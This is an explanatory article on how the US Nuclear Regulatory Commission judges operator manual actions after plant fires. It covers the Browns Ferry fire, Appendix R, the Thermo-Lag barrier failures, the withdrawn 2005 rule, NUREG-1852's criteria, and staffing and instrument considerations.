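# Crediting operator manual actions in nuclear plants: showing that they are feasible and reliable

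## Why a plant fire can require operators to act by hand

In nuclear fire protection, an operator manual action is a task that plant staff do by hand, outside the main control room, to keep a reactor safe after a fire. They might turn a valve's handwheel, open a circuit breaker, or pull a fuse. Operators normally do nearly all of this from the control room, using switches that work through electrical cables. A fire can burn the cables but leave the connected pumps and valves unharmed, and then operators can work the equipment only by going to it. In October 2007, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, published *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), a guide to judging when a plant may rely on these actions.

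### Keeping a stopped reactor cool

Operators can stop the nuclear reaction in seconds. They cannot stop the heat, because radioactive material in the fuel goes on decaying and warming the water around it. If nobody cools or replaces that water it boils away, and the fuel overheats. Engineers therefore distinguish two resting states. In hot shutdown the reaction has stopped but the reactor is still hot and needs cooling. Cold shutdown comes later, once the cooling systems have brought the temperature well down. (The exact definitions stand in each plant's technical specifications, the operating limits that go with its licence.)

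Because cooling is so important, plants duplicate the equipment for it. Redundant trains are two or more separate sets of equipment that can each perform the same safety function, and a typical US plant has two. If a pump in one train seizes, the other train can still provide cooling. This works as long as the trains fail independently, but their cables can make them vulnerable to the same fire. *Fire at the Nuclear Plant* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes the layout at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where cables from the switches, gauges and alarms on the control panels drop through the floor into a "cable spreading room" directly below and fan out from there to the whole plant. Two pumps can stand in separate rooms behind thick walls while their control cables run close together for part of the way, so a fire there could disable both pumps without reaching either.

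### The Browns Ferry fire

This happened at Browns Ferry on 22 March 1975. Workers had opened a seal in the wall between the cable spreading room and the Unit 1 reactor building to run extra cables, and they were closing it. The plant keeps the air pressure slightly higher on the spreading-room side, so air leaks through any gap. The workers were checking for this airflow with a candle, according to the NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975). The flame lit the temporary polyurethane seal, and a later NRC history records that the fire spread quickly into the cables.

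The NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry*, an entry in a collection of accident precursors, gives the following timeline. The fire began at about 12:20. Some 20 minutes later, controls and instruments started to behave oddly, especially those of the emergency core cooling systems. The operator shut the reactor down at 12:51. At 12:54 the plant lost electrical boards that powered cooling systems. At 1:00, about 40 minutes after the fire began, the valves on the main steam lines closed automatically, so steam from the decay heat could no longer reach the condenser or the turbine that drove the feedwater pump.

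Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that the fire damaged about 1,600 cables, 628 of them safety related. Safety equipment in both trains failed to work properly because the fire had damaged its control cabling. Operators also reported that lights on the control panels were giving them wrong information, so the fire that required them to act also made the information they relied on less reliable.

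The fire burned until 7:45 in the evening, though it could have been put out sooner. The NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013) describes a common fear at the time that water would cause short circuits and disable backup safety systems. Encouraged by the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, new plants had installed carbon dioxide systems in electrical areas, and the Browns Ferry spreading room had no fire hoses. Once people turned a single hose on the fire, they put it out within half an hour, according to the NRC (1980). In NUREG-1852, the NRC still warns that some plant staff may hesitate to put water on an electrical fire, and that the delay could make it burn longer.

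### What Appendix R requires

NRC investigators concluded that Browns Ferry had redundant trains, but that poor separation between their cables had made the redundancy ineffective. They recommended some combination of electrical isolation, distance, fire barriers and automatic sprinklers. After several years of argument and review with the industry, the NRC turned these recommendations into regulation in November 1980, as Appendix R to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 50). Appendix R applies to plants that were operating before 1 January 1979. Newer plants must meet largely the same requirements as conditions of their licences.

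In the 1980 rule, the NRC specified the fire protection a plant must have, because it held that nobody can predict the particular conditions in which a fire will start and spread. It did not define a worst-case fire and ask each licensee (the company that holds the plant's operating licence) to show that the plant would survive it. Section III.G sets the requirements for one "fire area" at a time. The NRC defines a fire area as a part of a building that fire-resistant walls, floors and roofs close off from the rest, with seals of equal rating in every opening.

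Paragraph III.G.1 requires that one train of the systems for hot shutdown remain free of fire damage after any single fire. For cold shutdown, the fire may damage both trains, provided that staff can repair what they need within 72 hours. The rule also tolerates the loss of both trains of equipment used only to limit other kinds of accident. It is stricter for the shutdown systems because losing them can lead directly to core damage, while losing accident equipment after a fire does not by itself endanger the public.

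Paragraph III.G.2 deals with the dangerous layout, where both hot shutdown trains have cables or equipment in the same fire area. Outside the reactor's containment building, the licensee must protect one of them in one of three ways:

1. a fire barrier between the trains with a 3-hour rating;
2. more than 20 feet of horizontal distance between them with nothing combustible in the gap, plus fire detectors and an automatic suppression system such as sprinklers;
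3. a barrier with a 1-hour rating around one train, plus detectors and automatic suppression.

The numbers are reasoned judgements. Insurers of well-protected industrial sites generally wanted barriers that would last 2 to 4 hours in a standard furnace test. The NRC chose 3 because a nuclear plant contains relatively little to burn but a fire there can have serious consequences. Sprinklers start only when a fire has made enough smoke or heat to trigger them, so the 1-hour barrier has to confine the damage to one train until they put the fire out. The NRC's *Fire Protection Program* (2005), a proposed amendment that the agency later withdrew, ranked the 3-hour barrier as generally the most protective of the three options and called all of them sufficient.

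Some rooms cannot meet any of these. In a cable spreading room, for example, the trains may be too close together. Paragraph III.G.3 then requires a way to shut down that does not depend on anything in that area. The licensee can reroute or modify existing systems ("alternative" shutdown) or build new ones for the purpose ("dedicated" shutdown), and must also install fire detection and fixed suppression in the area. General Design Criterion 19, as the NRC summarises it, already required equipment outside the control room that could bring the reactor promptly to hot shutdown.

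Licensees may use manual actions under III.G.1, where the fire area does not contain both trains, and under III.G.3, as part of alternative or dedicated shutdown. Neither use needs an exemption, which is NRC permission for one plant to depart from a stated requirement, although the 1980 rule did require licensees to submit their III.G.3 designs for approval. Paragraph III.G.2 does not list manual actions among its three options, so a pre-1979 plant needs an exemption to rely on one there in place of the barrier or the distance. The industry and the NRC disagreed about this in the 2000s. However, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Expectations with Appendix R Paragraph III.G.2 Operator Manual Actions* (2006), a licensee that has protected one train by a listed method may consider manual actions to deal with fire damage to the other, within the terms of its own fire protection programme and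 licence.

The same manual action, such as turning a handwheel, may or may not need an exemption, depending on where the cables run. NUREG-1852 acknowledges that the actions that need an exemption are often identical to those that don't, and it sets the same goals for all of them.

CustomsMobile's copy of the federal code still included Appendix R on 26 August 2026, but Part 50, which contains it, is under revision. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that a proposed rule of July 2026 covers Part 50 and other parts, and that the agency aims to put a final version before its commissioners around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

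### How a burning cable moves a valve

Fire can burn the insulation off cables, letting bare conductors touch each other or the metal tray that carries them, as Lochbaum (2014) explains of the Browns Ferry fire in *An Electrical Cable Fire at the Quad Cities Nuclear Plant*. These failures can be worse than a cut cable, which would leave equipment in its existing state and unable to respond to its switch.

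A cable might connect a control room switch to a motor-operated valve that normally stands open in the pipe from a cooling pump. If the fire breaks a conductor in the cable (an open circuit), the valve stays open and no longer responds to the switch. If a conductor touches the grounded cable tray (a short to ground), a fuse will probably blow, with much the same effect. But if a live conductor touches the one that carries the "close" signal (a hot short), current flows as if someone had turned the switch, and the motor closes the valve, blocking the pump's flow. When fire damage to cables makes equipment start, stop or move without a command, the event is called a spurious operation.

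The valve may not move now when the operator in the control room turns the switch to "open", because the cable is still burning. Someone has to go to the valve, cut the power to its motor so that the motor cannot close it again, and open it with the handwheel.

Operating a valve by hand may also fail. Valve motors have overload devices that cut the current when the motor strains, but some plants bypass them. A hot short can then keep the motor pushing after the valve has reached the end of its travel, until the mechanism is too tight or too damaged for anyone to turn by hand. If the device is not bypassed, the hot short can trip it and leave the valve without power. A plan for an operator to open a valve locally therefore depends on an assumption about what the fire did to the valve beforehand.

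### Acting before the damage or after it

NUREG-1852 defines operator manual actions as those that operators take on plant equipment outside the main control room to reach and keep hot shutdown in a fire. The definition excludes repairs and the steps involved in abandoning the control room. An action includes working out that it is needed, deciding to do it, fetching tools and procedures, getting to the equipment, doing the task and checking that it worked.

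The NRC divides these actions by what triggers them. Staff take a preventive action under the fire procedure once they have confirmed a fire and know where it is, without further diagnosis and even if every reading in the plant is still normal. For the valve above, an operator would open the breaker that feeds its motor while the valve is still open. If a hot short comes later, the motor has no power and the valve stays open. Pulling fuses to cut power to a circuit has a similar purpose.

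Operators take a reactive action in response to a change that has already happened. For example, when a closed valve makes the flow drop, an operator notices the low reading, uses the procedure to trace it to the valve, and somebody goes to reopen it. The reading that prompts the action is called the cue. Every later step depends on the cue being present and correct, which it might not have been at Browns Ferry.

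Preventive actions are usually faster because they skip the diagnosis. But opening the breaker prevents the control room from operating the valve, even if the fire would never have reached its cable, and the operator opening it can't do other work in the meantime. A fire that threatens a dozen cables could call for a dozen such actions, most of which will turn out to have been unnecessary.

### Possible once, or dependable

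Fire barriers are passive, so they work without having to detect a fire. For this reason, the NRC described them in 1980 as inherently reliable if people install and maintain them properly. When a licensee wants credit for a manual action instead, meaning that the plant's safety analysis relies on the action succeeding, it is replacing a barrier with something a person must do. In a 2003 planning paper that the NRC quoted in its proposed amendment, the agency's staff accepted that this replacement can increase risk, perhaps minimally for a simple action but significantly if the action turns out not to be feasible.

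NUREG-1852 therefore sets two tests. An action is feasible if analysis and a timed demonstration show that it can be done in the time available, which runs from the cue to the harm that follows if nobody acts. An action is reliable if it is feasible and different crews can repeat it within that time, under somewhat varying conditions, with a high rate of success. In the NRC's example, a crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

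Three successes in three attempts would not show that the action is reliable either. A crew that fails one time in five will still succeed in all three attempts about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51). Those attempts would also take place without smoke, and probably with a handwheel that turns freely. The guide relies mainly on extra time, a margin between the time the action needs and the time the fire allows, together with conditions on staffing, equipment and training. It does not require dozens of repetitions, and its definition does not attach a number to "high success rate".

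That omission arises because NUREG-1852 uses deterministic analysis, which assumes a serious fire and checks whether the plant, or the action, meets fixed criteria. An action therefore either passes or fails. A probabilistic analysis instead estimates how likely each fire and each failure is, and combines these estimates into a probability of reactor damage. The NRC expects a short justification to be enough when the task is simple and several hours are available. When the task is complicated and tens of minutes at most are available, it concedes that an all-or-none evaluation may not be possible.

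## How a manual action gains regulatory approval

The NRC needed a method for judging manual actions because its inspectors found plants already relying on them without permission. Many of those plants had first tried to comply with paragraph III.G.2 by installing a fire barrier that turned out not to work.

### Thermo-Lag

During the 1980s, many licensees protected cable trays and conduits with Thermo-Lag 330-1 to provide the rated barriers that Appendix R calls for. In the early 1990s, the material failed fire endurance tests, and the NRC ruled the barriers inoperable. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, later wrote that the material burned like "treated plywood".

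The NRC asked the affected plants to compensate with measures such as fire watches, in which staff patrol an area looking for signs of fire. A fire watch can find a fire only after it has started, and staff sometimes missed their patrols. POGO quotes a 1998 letter in which Representative Ed Markey listed the reasons for missed watches, including sleep, a stuck elevator and a heroin overdose.

By 1998 some licensees had made too little progress on replacing or upgrading the barriers, so the NRC issued orders that became part of their licences. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS, 2005), an advocacy group, counted 17 orders covering 24 reactor units. Between 1998 and 2001, the licensees under order reported in writing that they had finished the work.

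In 2000 the NRC began a programme of systematic inspections that covered each plant's ability to shut down after a fire. Inspectors noticed that many licensees had neither fixed their Thermo-Lag nor separated the cables. According to the NRC, some were relying on manual actions as a permanent solution and had never applied for an exemption.

In June 2002 a representative of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, told the NRC that unapproved manual actions had been common even before the problems with Thermo-Lag arose. He said that licensees had based them on their understanding of past practice and NRC guidance.

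### The 2002 dispute and the 2003 inspection criteria

In November 2001 the NRC trained its regional inspectors on the issue, and the NEI asked for a copy of the lesson plan. Two months later the NEI wrote to the NRC, claiming that the regulations did not prohibit manual actions. Some licensees argued that paragraph III.G.1 allowed them even where both trains were in the same fire area. Others pointed out that III.G.2 does not specifically forbid them.

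The NRC replied in May 2002 that any plant was breaking the rule if it used a manual action in place of the means listed in III.G.2 without an exemption. The agency's lawyers had no legal objection, and an internal committee that screens new requirements found that the reply did not impose any.

The NRC now had many violations to deal with, and some were much more dangerous than others. Opening a breaker in the next building within two hours is less risky than finding a valve in a smoky corridor within ten minutes, even if neither action is approved. In March 2003 the agency revised Inspection Procedure 71111.05 to give inspectors criteria for telling such cases apart. It based the criteria on its inspectors' experience with manual actions under III.G.3, where the rules already allowed them. An unapproved action that met the criteria was still a violation, but the NRC regarded it as having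 low or no safety significance.

These criteria were meant for temporary measures. Inspectors used them to decide whether an action was feasible enough to rely on while the plant corrected the underlying problem. Under a 1998 policy, the NRC could also choose not to penalise a licensee that accepted it was in violation, promptly took compensatory measures and corrected the problem within a reasonable time.

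The NRC expected many exemption requests from plants that wanted to keep their manual actions permanently. It had approved a large number of exemptions for 60 licensees when plants first had to comply with Appendix R. Counts of all exemptions from the fire rules range from 850 (NIRS) to more than 1,200 (NEI). NIRS quotes an NRC staff member who complained that the industry was using a "threat of '1000 exemptions'" against the agency. In 2003 the NRC decided that it would be more efficient to change the rule.

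### What the 2005 proposal would have allowed

The proposed rule of March 2005 would have added manual actions to III.G.2 as a fourth option, numbered (c-1), alongside the barriers and the 20-foot separation. A new paragraph, III.P, set the conditions. The licensee would have to:

- analyse each action against a timeline running from the detection of the fire to stable hot shutdown, and show that fire would not disable the equipment the operator needed;
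- write the action into plant procedures and train operators on it;
- keep the necessary people on site at all times and the necessary equipment within reach;
- have an established crew demonstrate the action before relying on it, and repeat the demonstration periodically.

A licensee that met these conditions would not have needed the NRC's permission. It would have kept the analysis on file, and inspectors would have checked it during their fire inspections every three years.

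Most of this was uncontroversial within the industry, which objected mainly to two other conditions. One required fire detectors and an automatic suppression system in the room where the fire might occur. The NRC reasoned that two of the three existing options already required these, and that only the 3-hour barrier was good enough to do without them, because a fire was very unlikely to last longer than three hours with nobody fighting it. It said that experience in nuclear and other industries showed that people were nowhere near as reliable as a 3-hour barrier when they were the only layer of protection.

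The other was a time margin. III.P required the timeline to include one that "reasonably accounts for all important variables", such as differences between the analysis and the real fire, or between crews. The rule text did not specify a number. On the advice of an expert panel, a draft guide published with it suggested that the time available should be at least twice the time the action normally takes, so a 15-minute action would need at least 30 minutes available.

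### The industry's objections

Licensees and the NEI argued first that the rule was a backfit, meaning a new or changed requirement that the NRC imposes on a plant it has already licensed. The agency must normally show that a backfit would substantially increase protection and that the increase would justify the cost. They argued that NRC guidance had already allowed manual actions, so setting new conditions for them changed the requirements.

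The NRC rejected this in its *Response to Public Comments on the Proposed Operator Manual Actions Rule*. It held that its past failure to object had not changed the requirement in III.G.2. An inspector who had seen a manual action and not objected had not approved it, because the NRC does not approve departures from its rules through inspection reports.

The NRC seems to have been right about the wording of the rule, since a list of three required means is hard to read as permission to use a fourth. But the industry's confusion was real. The agency itself attributed the spread of unapproved actions to a misunderstanding of past practice and existing guidance, and it adopted its 1998 enforcement policy in response to what appeared to be a widespread misunderstanding of the requirements. The guidance was probably not very clear if so many licensees misread it for so long.

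The second objection was to automatic suppression. Commenters said that each plant had already analysed its fire hazards and put sprinklers where they were needed. They estimated that adding more would cost $10 million to $100 million per site, and said the extra water pipes could raise the risk of flooding. They also asked how sprinklers in one room could help an operator turn a valve in another.

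The NRC answered the last point well, replying that suppression can slow the fire and so give the operator more time. It also said that a plant could justify covering only part of a room, depending on what was there to burn, and that whether flooding was a concern would depend on the site. On cost, it said only that it had based the requirement on safety and had not considered cost.

The industry's third complaint was that the time margin counted the same caution twice. Engineers already make pessimistic assumptions when they calculate how long a reactor can go without cooling, so operators probably have more time than calculated. Doubling the operator's time as well would force plants to redo expensive analyses without improving safety. Some commenters added that the NRC did not require proof of reliability for other operator actions, such as those in the emergency operating procedures.

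The NRC still wanted extra time because smoke and other effects of a fire are so uncertain, but it accepted that a factor of two might be too much or too little for a given action. A licensee could either show that its analysis already covered the uncertainties or add a margin for those it did not.

### The critics' objections

Other opponents thought that the NRC should not accept manual actions in place of barriers. NIRS argued that a barrier has to pass a standard furnace test, which anyone can repeat, and that no comparable test exists for a person. A demonstration cannot reproduce smoke, radiation or fear. Unlike a barrier, an operator also cannot act until someone has detected the fire, worked out what it has damaged and sent the operator to the right place. NIRS noted that timelines usually start at detection, or when equipment fails, so they leave out any time the fire burned unnoticed.

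It was also worried about how many manual actions plants were using. One plant, Shearon Harris, had replaced barriers and cable separation with more than 100 unapproved manual actions, according to NIRS, and the NRC had set no limit on the number. Under the proposed rule, licensees could adopt more without applying for exemptions, which would deprive the public of its chance to review and challenge them.

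POGO had made similar objections to draft criteria that the NRC published in November 2003. It called sending an employee into the plant during a fire a "suicide mission", and complained that the draft did not say how many operators an action would need or what training they would receive. It wanted every operator to complete the action, within a time limit set by the NRC, before the agency approved it. The 2005 proposal required only one established crew to show that the action worked. The time margin was supposed to cover the differences between that crew and the others, although the NRC expected all crews to perform the actions successfully over time.

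The NRC answered the objection that people are not equivalent to barriers by saying that it had called the protection "comparable, not equivalent" to the 20-foot and 1-hour options, and only where the room also had detectors and automatic suppression. It said any increase in risk would be minimal if the actions were feasible and reliable. It also said that its inspectors would keep checking the actions, and that the three existing options did not require an exemption either.

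This does not really meet the objection. NIRS had asked for an analysis showing that manual actions could do the job of a barrier, and the NRC repeated its earlier conclusion that they could. The NRC also relied on recent inspections, which it said in the proposed rule had found no major issues with manual actions. But NIRS quoted NRC staff who said that a typical inspection covered only three to five of a plant's fire areas and that they had not yet inspected every plant. One of them, a former operator, suspected that some actions in use could not be done in the time assumed.

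However, the critics were comparing manual actions with barriers that work as rated. Thermo-Lag was also supposed to be a qualified barrier, and it was in plants for years before anyone established that it would fail early. NIRS's letter reports that in April 2005 two more barrier systems, rated at 1 hour and 3 hours, failed the furnace test after 15 and 54 minutes. These failures support NIRS in one respect, because a standard test eventually exposed them and manual actions had no such test. But they also show that a plant may be less protected than a barrier's rating indicates if it replaces a manual action with that barrier.

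### Withdrawal

The NRC withdrew the proposed rule on 6 March 2006, after receiving about 80 comments from 14 individuals and organisations, most of whom opposed it. The agency explained in the Federal Register (2006) that the rule would not have achieved its purpose of avoiding exemption requests. Many rooms had no automatic suppression, and some actions would not meet the other criteria, so licensees would have had to apply for exemptions from the new rule instead of the old one. One commenter expected about 20 exemption requests for each reactor.

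Two of the critics, NIRS and the Union of Concerned Scientists, agreed with the withdrawal. The NEI, which represents the industry, was disappointed and continued to claim that requiring exemptions was a backfit. The industry had helped keep the exemption system in place by arguing that the rule would produce too many exemption requests.

In June 2006 the NRC explained the consequences in Regulatory Issue Summary 2006-10, a notice that sets out the agency's position without creating new requirements. The NRC ended its lenient 1998 policy on 5 September. From that date, licensees relying on unapproved actions had six months to begin correcting them and three years to finish.

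The NRC did not count a letter from the licensee or the minutes of a meeting as approval. For a pre-1979 plant, even a safety evaluation report (the document in which NRC staff record their technical review) was not enough without an exemption. If the report had accepted the action and its reasoning still held, however, staff expected to grant the exemption without further review. An exemption applied only to the plant and conditions it described, so a second plant with a nearly identical room had to apply for its own.

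### The status of NUREG-1852

When the NRC withdrew the rule, it said it would turn the criteria it had developed into guidance for its staff to use when reviewing exemption requests and other licensing applications. It published this guidance the following year as NUREG-1852.

NUREG-1852 is a non-binding guide for NRC reviewers. A licensee may use another method to show that an action is feasible and reliable, and NRC staff may accept it. But a licensee that wants approval has good reason to follow the guide, since it describes what the reviewer will probably look for.

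An action that meets every criterion in NUREG-1852 does not automatically comply with the fire regulations. A pre-1979 plant still needs its exemption, and the NRC judges defence in depth separately. Defence in depth means having several layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any one of them. For fire, the layers are preventing fires, detecting and putting out those that start, and ensuring that the plant can shut down safely even if a fire keeps burning. A manual action belongs to the last layer, and NUREG-1852 covers only whether the action itself will work.

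A reviewer might refuse an exemption even when the manual action itself would probably pass. Suppose an operator needs 10 minutes to open a valve and has an hour to do it, and several crews have done it without difficulty along a route well away from the fire. If the room with the cables is full of combustible material and has no sprinklers, the plant would be relying on the operator to make up for a weakness in the other layers of fire protection. According to the Federal Register notice, staff deciding earlier requests considered how much time the operators had, along with three factors that aren't about the manual action: what there was to burn, whether the room needed automatic detection and suppression, and how well the plant could fight a fire by hand.

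Regulatory Guide 1.189 covers a plant's whole fire protection programme. *Fire Protection for Nuclear Power Plants* (2021), an NRC notice announcing the guide's fourth revision, describes it as "an approach that is acceptable to the NRC staff" for meeting the fire protection regulations. Licensees may propose a different approach, as they may under NUREG-1852.

### The routes open to a licensee

A licensee that finds an unapproved manual action in a III.G.2 area can restore the protection the rule requires, for example by replacing a barrier, moving cables or installing sprinklers. If the layout makes that impossible, the licensee can provide alternative or dedicated shutdown under III.G.3, which can still involve manual actions.

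The licensee of a pre-1979 plant can apply for an exemption under section 50.12 of the NRC's regulations to keep the action as it is. The application must identify all the relevant manual actions by fire area or fire scenario. Newer plants have their fire requirements in their licences, so they do not need an exemption from Appendix R. A licensee may be able to make some changes without asking the NRC if it can show inspectors that the action would not harm the plant's ability to shut down safely after a fire. Otherwise it needs a licence amendment.

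The remaining route is to change the basis of the fire protection programme. Since 2004, section 50.48(c) has let licensees adopt NFPA 805, a National Fire Protection Association standard, in place of the fixed requirements of Appendix R. Under this risk-informed, performance-based standard, the licensee estimates how likely different fires are and what damage they could do, and uses the results to decide what protection each area needs. This can justify a manual action in a room without automatic suppression, which the 2005 rule would not have allowed. But NRC staff quoted by NIRS observed that, according to the standard itself, relying on operators as the main means of recovery in place of fire protection features may increase risk.

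Adopting NFPA 805 takes a licence amendment and a good deal of analysis, so it makes little sense for a plant with a single unapproved action but is more attractive to one with dozens. To encourage the change, the NRC offered up to three years of enforcement discretion to licensees that had declared by the end of 2005 that they intended to adopt the standard, with further protection while the agency considered their applications.

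### The position in late 2026

These routes are still in place. A July 2026 copy of section 50.48 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the federal code, refers pre-1979 plants to Appendix R. The current version of Regulatory Guide 1.189 appears to be Revision 5, which the NRC announced in *Regulatory Guide* (2023). The revision corrects typographic errors and, according to the NRC, does not substantially change the guidance.

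The NRC is rewriting many of its other rules under Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, which called for a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. None of the resulting final rules appears to have changed what fire protection a plant must have, but approval is becoming quicker. Under a separate rule in force since 29 April 2026, fire protection exemptions and licence amendments can qualify for an exclusion from individual environmental assessments. The National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* (2026) notes that the substantive requirements stay the same. New hearing rules, described in the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), will generally put disputes over licence amendments on a 12-month schedule in proceedings announced from 3 December 2026.

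The licensing rule proposed in July 2026 may bring a bigger change. According to Power Magazine, a new section 50.220 would let licensees propose risk-informed or performance-based alternatives to fixed acceptance criteria without applying for an exemption. If that section covered the barrier ratings and distances in III.G.2, a plant might be able to justify a manual action much as the 2005 rule intended. It is unclear whether it would cover them, because the examples Power Magazine gives are limits on temperature, pressure and radiation dose.

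Ho Nieh, now the NRC's chairman, was an acting division director when he signed the notice telling licensees that they needed an exemption. Twenty years later, he called exemptions "inefficient" and "not predictable".

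## Staffing, equipment and working conditions

If an operator is timed opening a valve by hand in 12 minutes, that time holds only if someone is free to go, a control room reading shows which valve has closed, the radio works, and the handwheel turns. The NRC's NUREG-1852 sets criteria for each of these conditions. Some failures only delay the action, as when the operator has to put on breathing apparatus, and a generous time margin can absorb the delay. Extra time does not help if the valve has jammed, because the operator cannot open it.

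### Enough people without other duties

Under the staffing criterion, every shift should have enough trained people to perform all the manual actions a fire could require, within the times the analysis assumes. These people can be operators, maintenance staff or electrical technicians. The NRC lets a plant count people called in from home under its emergency plan, provided they would arrive in time, which probably limits those people to actions that can wait for an hour or more. But for alternative and dedicated shutdown, Section III.L of Appendix R requires the operators to be on site at all times and does not allow the plant to count members of the fire brigade.

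NUREG-1852 also rules out collateral duties, meaning other jobs the same person would have to do during the fire. Someone who may have to perform a manual action should not also be responsible for fighting that fire, security or running the control room. An operator can serve in the fire brigade on a given shift only if someone else takes over the operator's manual action.

Staffing a separate operator for manual actions is expensive, because filling one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. The NRC concedes that a separate operator may seem redundant when a member of the fire brigade could perform the action. But it is concerned that the two jobs could interfere with each other, so that the person does one badly or fails at both.

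NRC staff were once less strict about this, concluding that three operators could make a single-reactor plant safe in most events. They thought it reasonable to use the other two on the shift as firefighters, because those two mostly did routine work that they could interrupt. But a cable fire creates extra work outside the control room just when the fire brigade needs those two operators.

The NRC's *Shift Staffing at Nuclear Power Plants* (1991) describes a case in which two operators were needed for two jobs at once. Shortly before midnight on 15 June 1991, lightning struck the switchyard at the Yankee-Rowe plant in Massachusetts, starting a fire, cutting off outside power and the normal telephones, and causing the reactor to shut down. The plant had a fire brigade of five, but two of them were auxiliary operators who had to start a steam-driven emergency pump, so they did not go to the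 fire. The shift was also late in notifying the governments of Vermont and Massachusetts. The two operators may well have made the right choice, but the plant had been relying on each of them for both jobs.

Federal staffing rules do not prevent this, because section 50.54(m) sets a minimum only for licensed operators. It does not cover the unlicensed staff who do much of the work outside the control room, or require plants to check that a shift can perform every task an event requires. Researchers who visited seven plants for the NRC's *Results of Shift Staffing Study* (1995) found that none used a systematic method to decide how many people a shift needed, and that five put licensed operators in the fire brigade. The plants generally had more staff than the rules required, though. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Shift Staffing*, the agency did not think it had enough evidence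 to justify new requirements and closed the issue without any.

Collateral duties can also take the shift technical adviser away from the shift supervisor. The adviser is an engineer who helps the supervisor understand how an accident is developing. The Vermont Yankee plant wanted the adviser to lead the fire brigade whenever an event involved a fire, and the NRC's *Collateral Duties of Shift Engineer (Shift Technical Adviser) as Fire Brigade Leader* (1992) refers to a year and a half of meetings and letters on the subject. Under that arrangement, the supervisor would lose the adviser's help in the kind of event most likely to produce confusing readings.

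### How an action can pass alone and fail in a fire

Suppose that a fire closes three valves at once. Each takes 12 minutes to reopen, and each must be open within 25 minutes to prevent harm. If the licensee tests each action separately, all three pass with a margin of 13 minutes. But one operator working alone would finish them after 12, 24 and 36 minutes, so the third would be 11 minutes too late. Two operators would finish all three within 24 minutes, leaving a margin of one minute. If one of the two is also in the fire brigade, only one is left to reopen the valves, and the third is again too late.

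For this reason, no fixed number of manual actions is acceptable at every plant. John Forester and Alan Kolaczkowski of Sandia National Laboratories made this point in a 2003 letter report on the draft criteria. They wrote that a plant with ten people available for five simultaneous actions can probably take credit for all five, while a plant with only one person may struggle to justify more than one or two. *Response to Markey Qs* (Brown, 2004) discusses making the letter report public.

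The analysis also has to include work that is not on the list of manual actions. Forester and Kolaczkowski mention checking whether instruments are reliable, assessing damage, notifying the authorities, helping the firefighters and dealing with injured colleagues. A supervisor may also be reluctant to release people from the control room.

A licensee should work out staffing for each fire scenario and provide enough people for the most demanding one. This may not be the scenario with the most actions, because six actions spread over several hours may need fewer people than three in the first half hour. The licensee should also assume the smallest crew that could be on duty, which is usually a night shift before any support staff arrive.

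An operator may be on the far side of the plant when the fire starts, or may have to put equipment back in order before leaving it. If such delays are typical for the job, the NRC expects the licensee to include them in the time required, which covers everything from diagnosing the need for the action to confirming that it worked. The timed demonstration should therefore use the minimum crew, starting from where its members would normally be.

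### Readings that survive the fire

Operators need instruments to show which action is needed, to guide the people doing it and to confirm that it worked. These instruments and their cables and power supplies have to survive the fire.

In 1984 the NRC listed the minimum readings that a plant should protect, such as the pressure and water level in the reactor system. These show whether the reactor is in trouble, but they may not show why. The NRC gives the example of a falling level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. A valve may have closed by itself, but operators cannot tell which one from the level alone. Plants that followed the 1984 list typically did not protect the alarms, indicator lights, pressure gauges and flow meters that could identify the valve. Without these instruments, operators have to search for the fault, which uses up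 the time available.

A wrong reading can be worse than a missing one. Forester and Kolaczkowski describe a pump that operators are supposed to stop immediately if an alarm indicates that it is overheating. If fire damage sets off the alarm and there is no second reading to check, they may shut down a working pump that they need.

Several readings help only if they fail separately. Two meters may share a power supply, or one reading may be calculated from another. For example, plants use the pressure of the cooling water to calculate how far the water is below its boiling point. If a damaged cable makes the pressure read too high, the calculated boiling point is also too high, and the water appears to be safely below boiling. An operator might compare the two readings, see that they agree and conclude that both are right, although they come from the same faulty signal.

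A meter that gives a plausible but false reading is more dangerous than one that has obviously failed. If a needle jumps to the end of its scale, the crew will probably ignore the meter and look for another, and the action will be late but may still succeed. The NRC therefore asks for enough independent readings to expose a plausible but false one. Alternatively, control room staff can send another operator to look at the equipment, although this takes time and keeps that operator from other work.

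### A change that raises no alarm

Operators sometimes miss a correct reading. When a valve closes by itself, the only sign in the control room may be that its "open" light has gone out and its "closed" light has come on. An operator busy with a fire can easily miss this change.

Suppose that harm occurs 20 minutes after a valve closes, and that operators need 12 minutes to diagnose the problem and reopen the valve. This leaves a margin of 8 minutes. If nobody notices the warning light for 10 minutes, however, the action will be 2 minutes late.

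The NRC suggests either stationing someone beside the equipment to watch it or having the fire procedure warn the crew to keep checking particular valves and pumps. An observer will notice a change quickly, but the plant has to count that person in its staffing. A warning requires no extra person, but it depends on a busy crew following it. If the crew checks every five minutes, a change could still go unnoticed for almost that long. The NRC asks for these measures only "to the extent feasible", so equipment that nobody can watch is not covered.

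Preventive actions avoid much of this problem, but the crew still needs to detect the fire, find the right room and check that the action worked.

### Reaching the equipment and working there

The licensee has to consider radiation, lighting, heat, humidity, smoke, toxic gas and noise, both where the operator will work and along the route there and back. The return route is included because the operator must be able to leave safely after finishing the job. Normal occupational radiation limits still apply because the NRC treats fires as events to be expected during a plant's life. Appendix R separately requires emergency lighting.

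A fire can worsen conditions even in rooms it does not reach. If it disables the ventilation, those rooms may become hot and humid, and water from sprinklers or hoses can spread across the floor. These conditions usually slow the operator down. When six experts considered a valve that took 4 minutes to close, they added 2 to 4 minutes for water on the floor or similar conditions. If thick smoke could significantly reduce visibility, however, the NRC advises that the plant should generally not credit the action.

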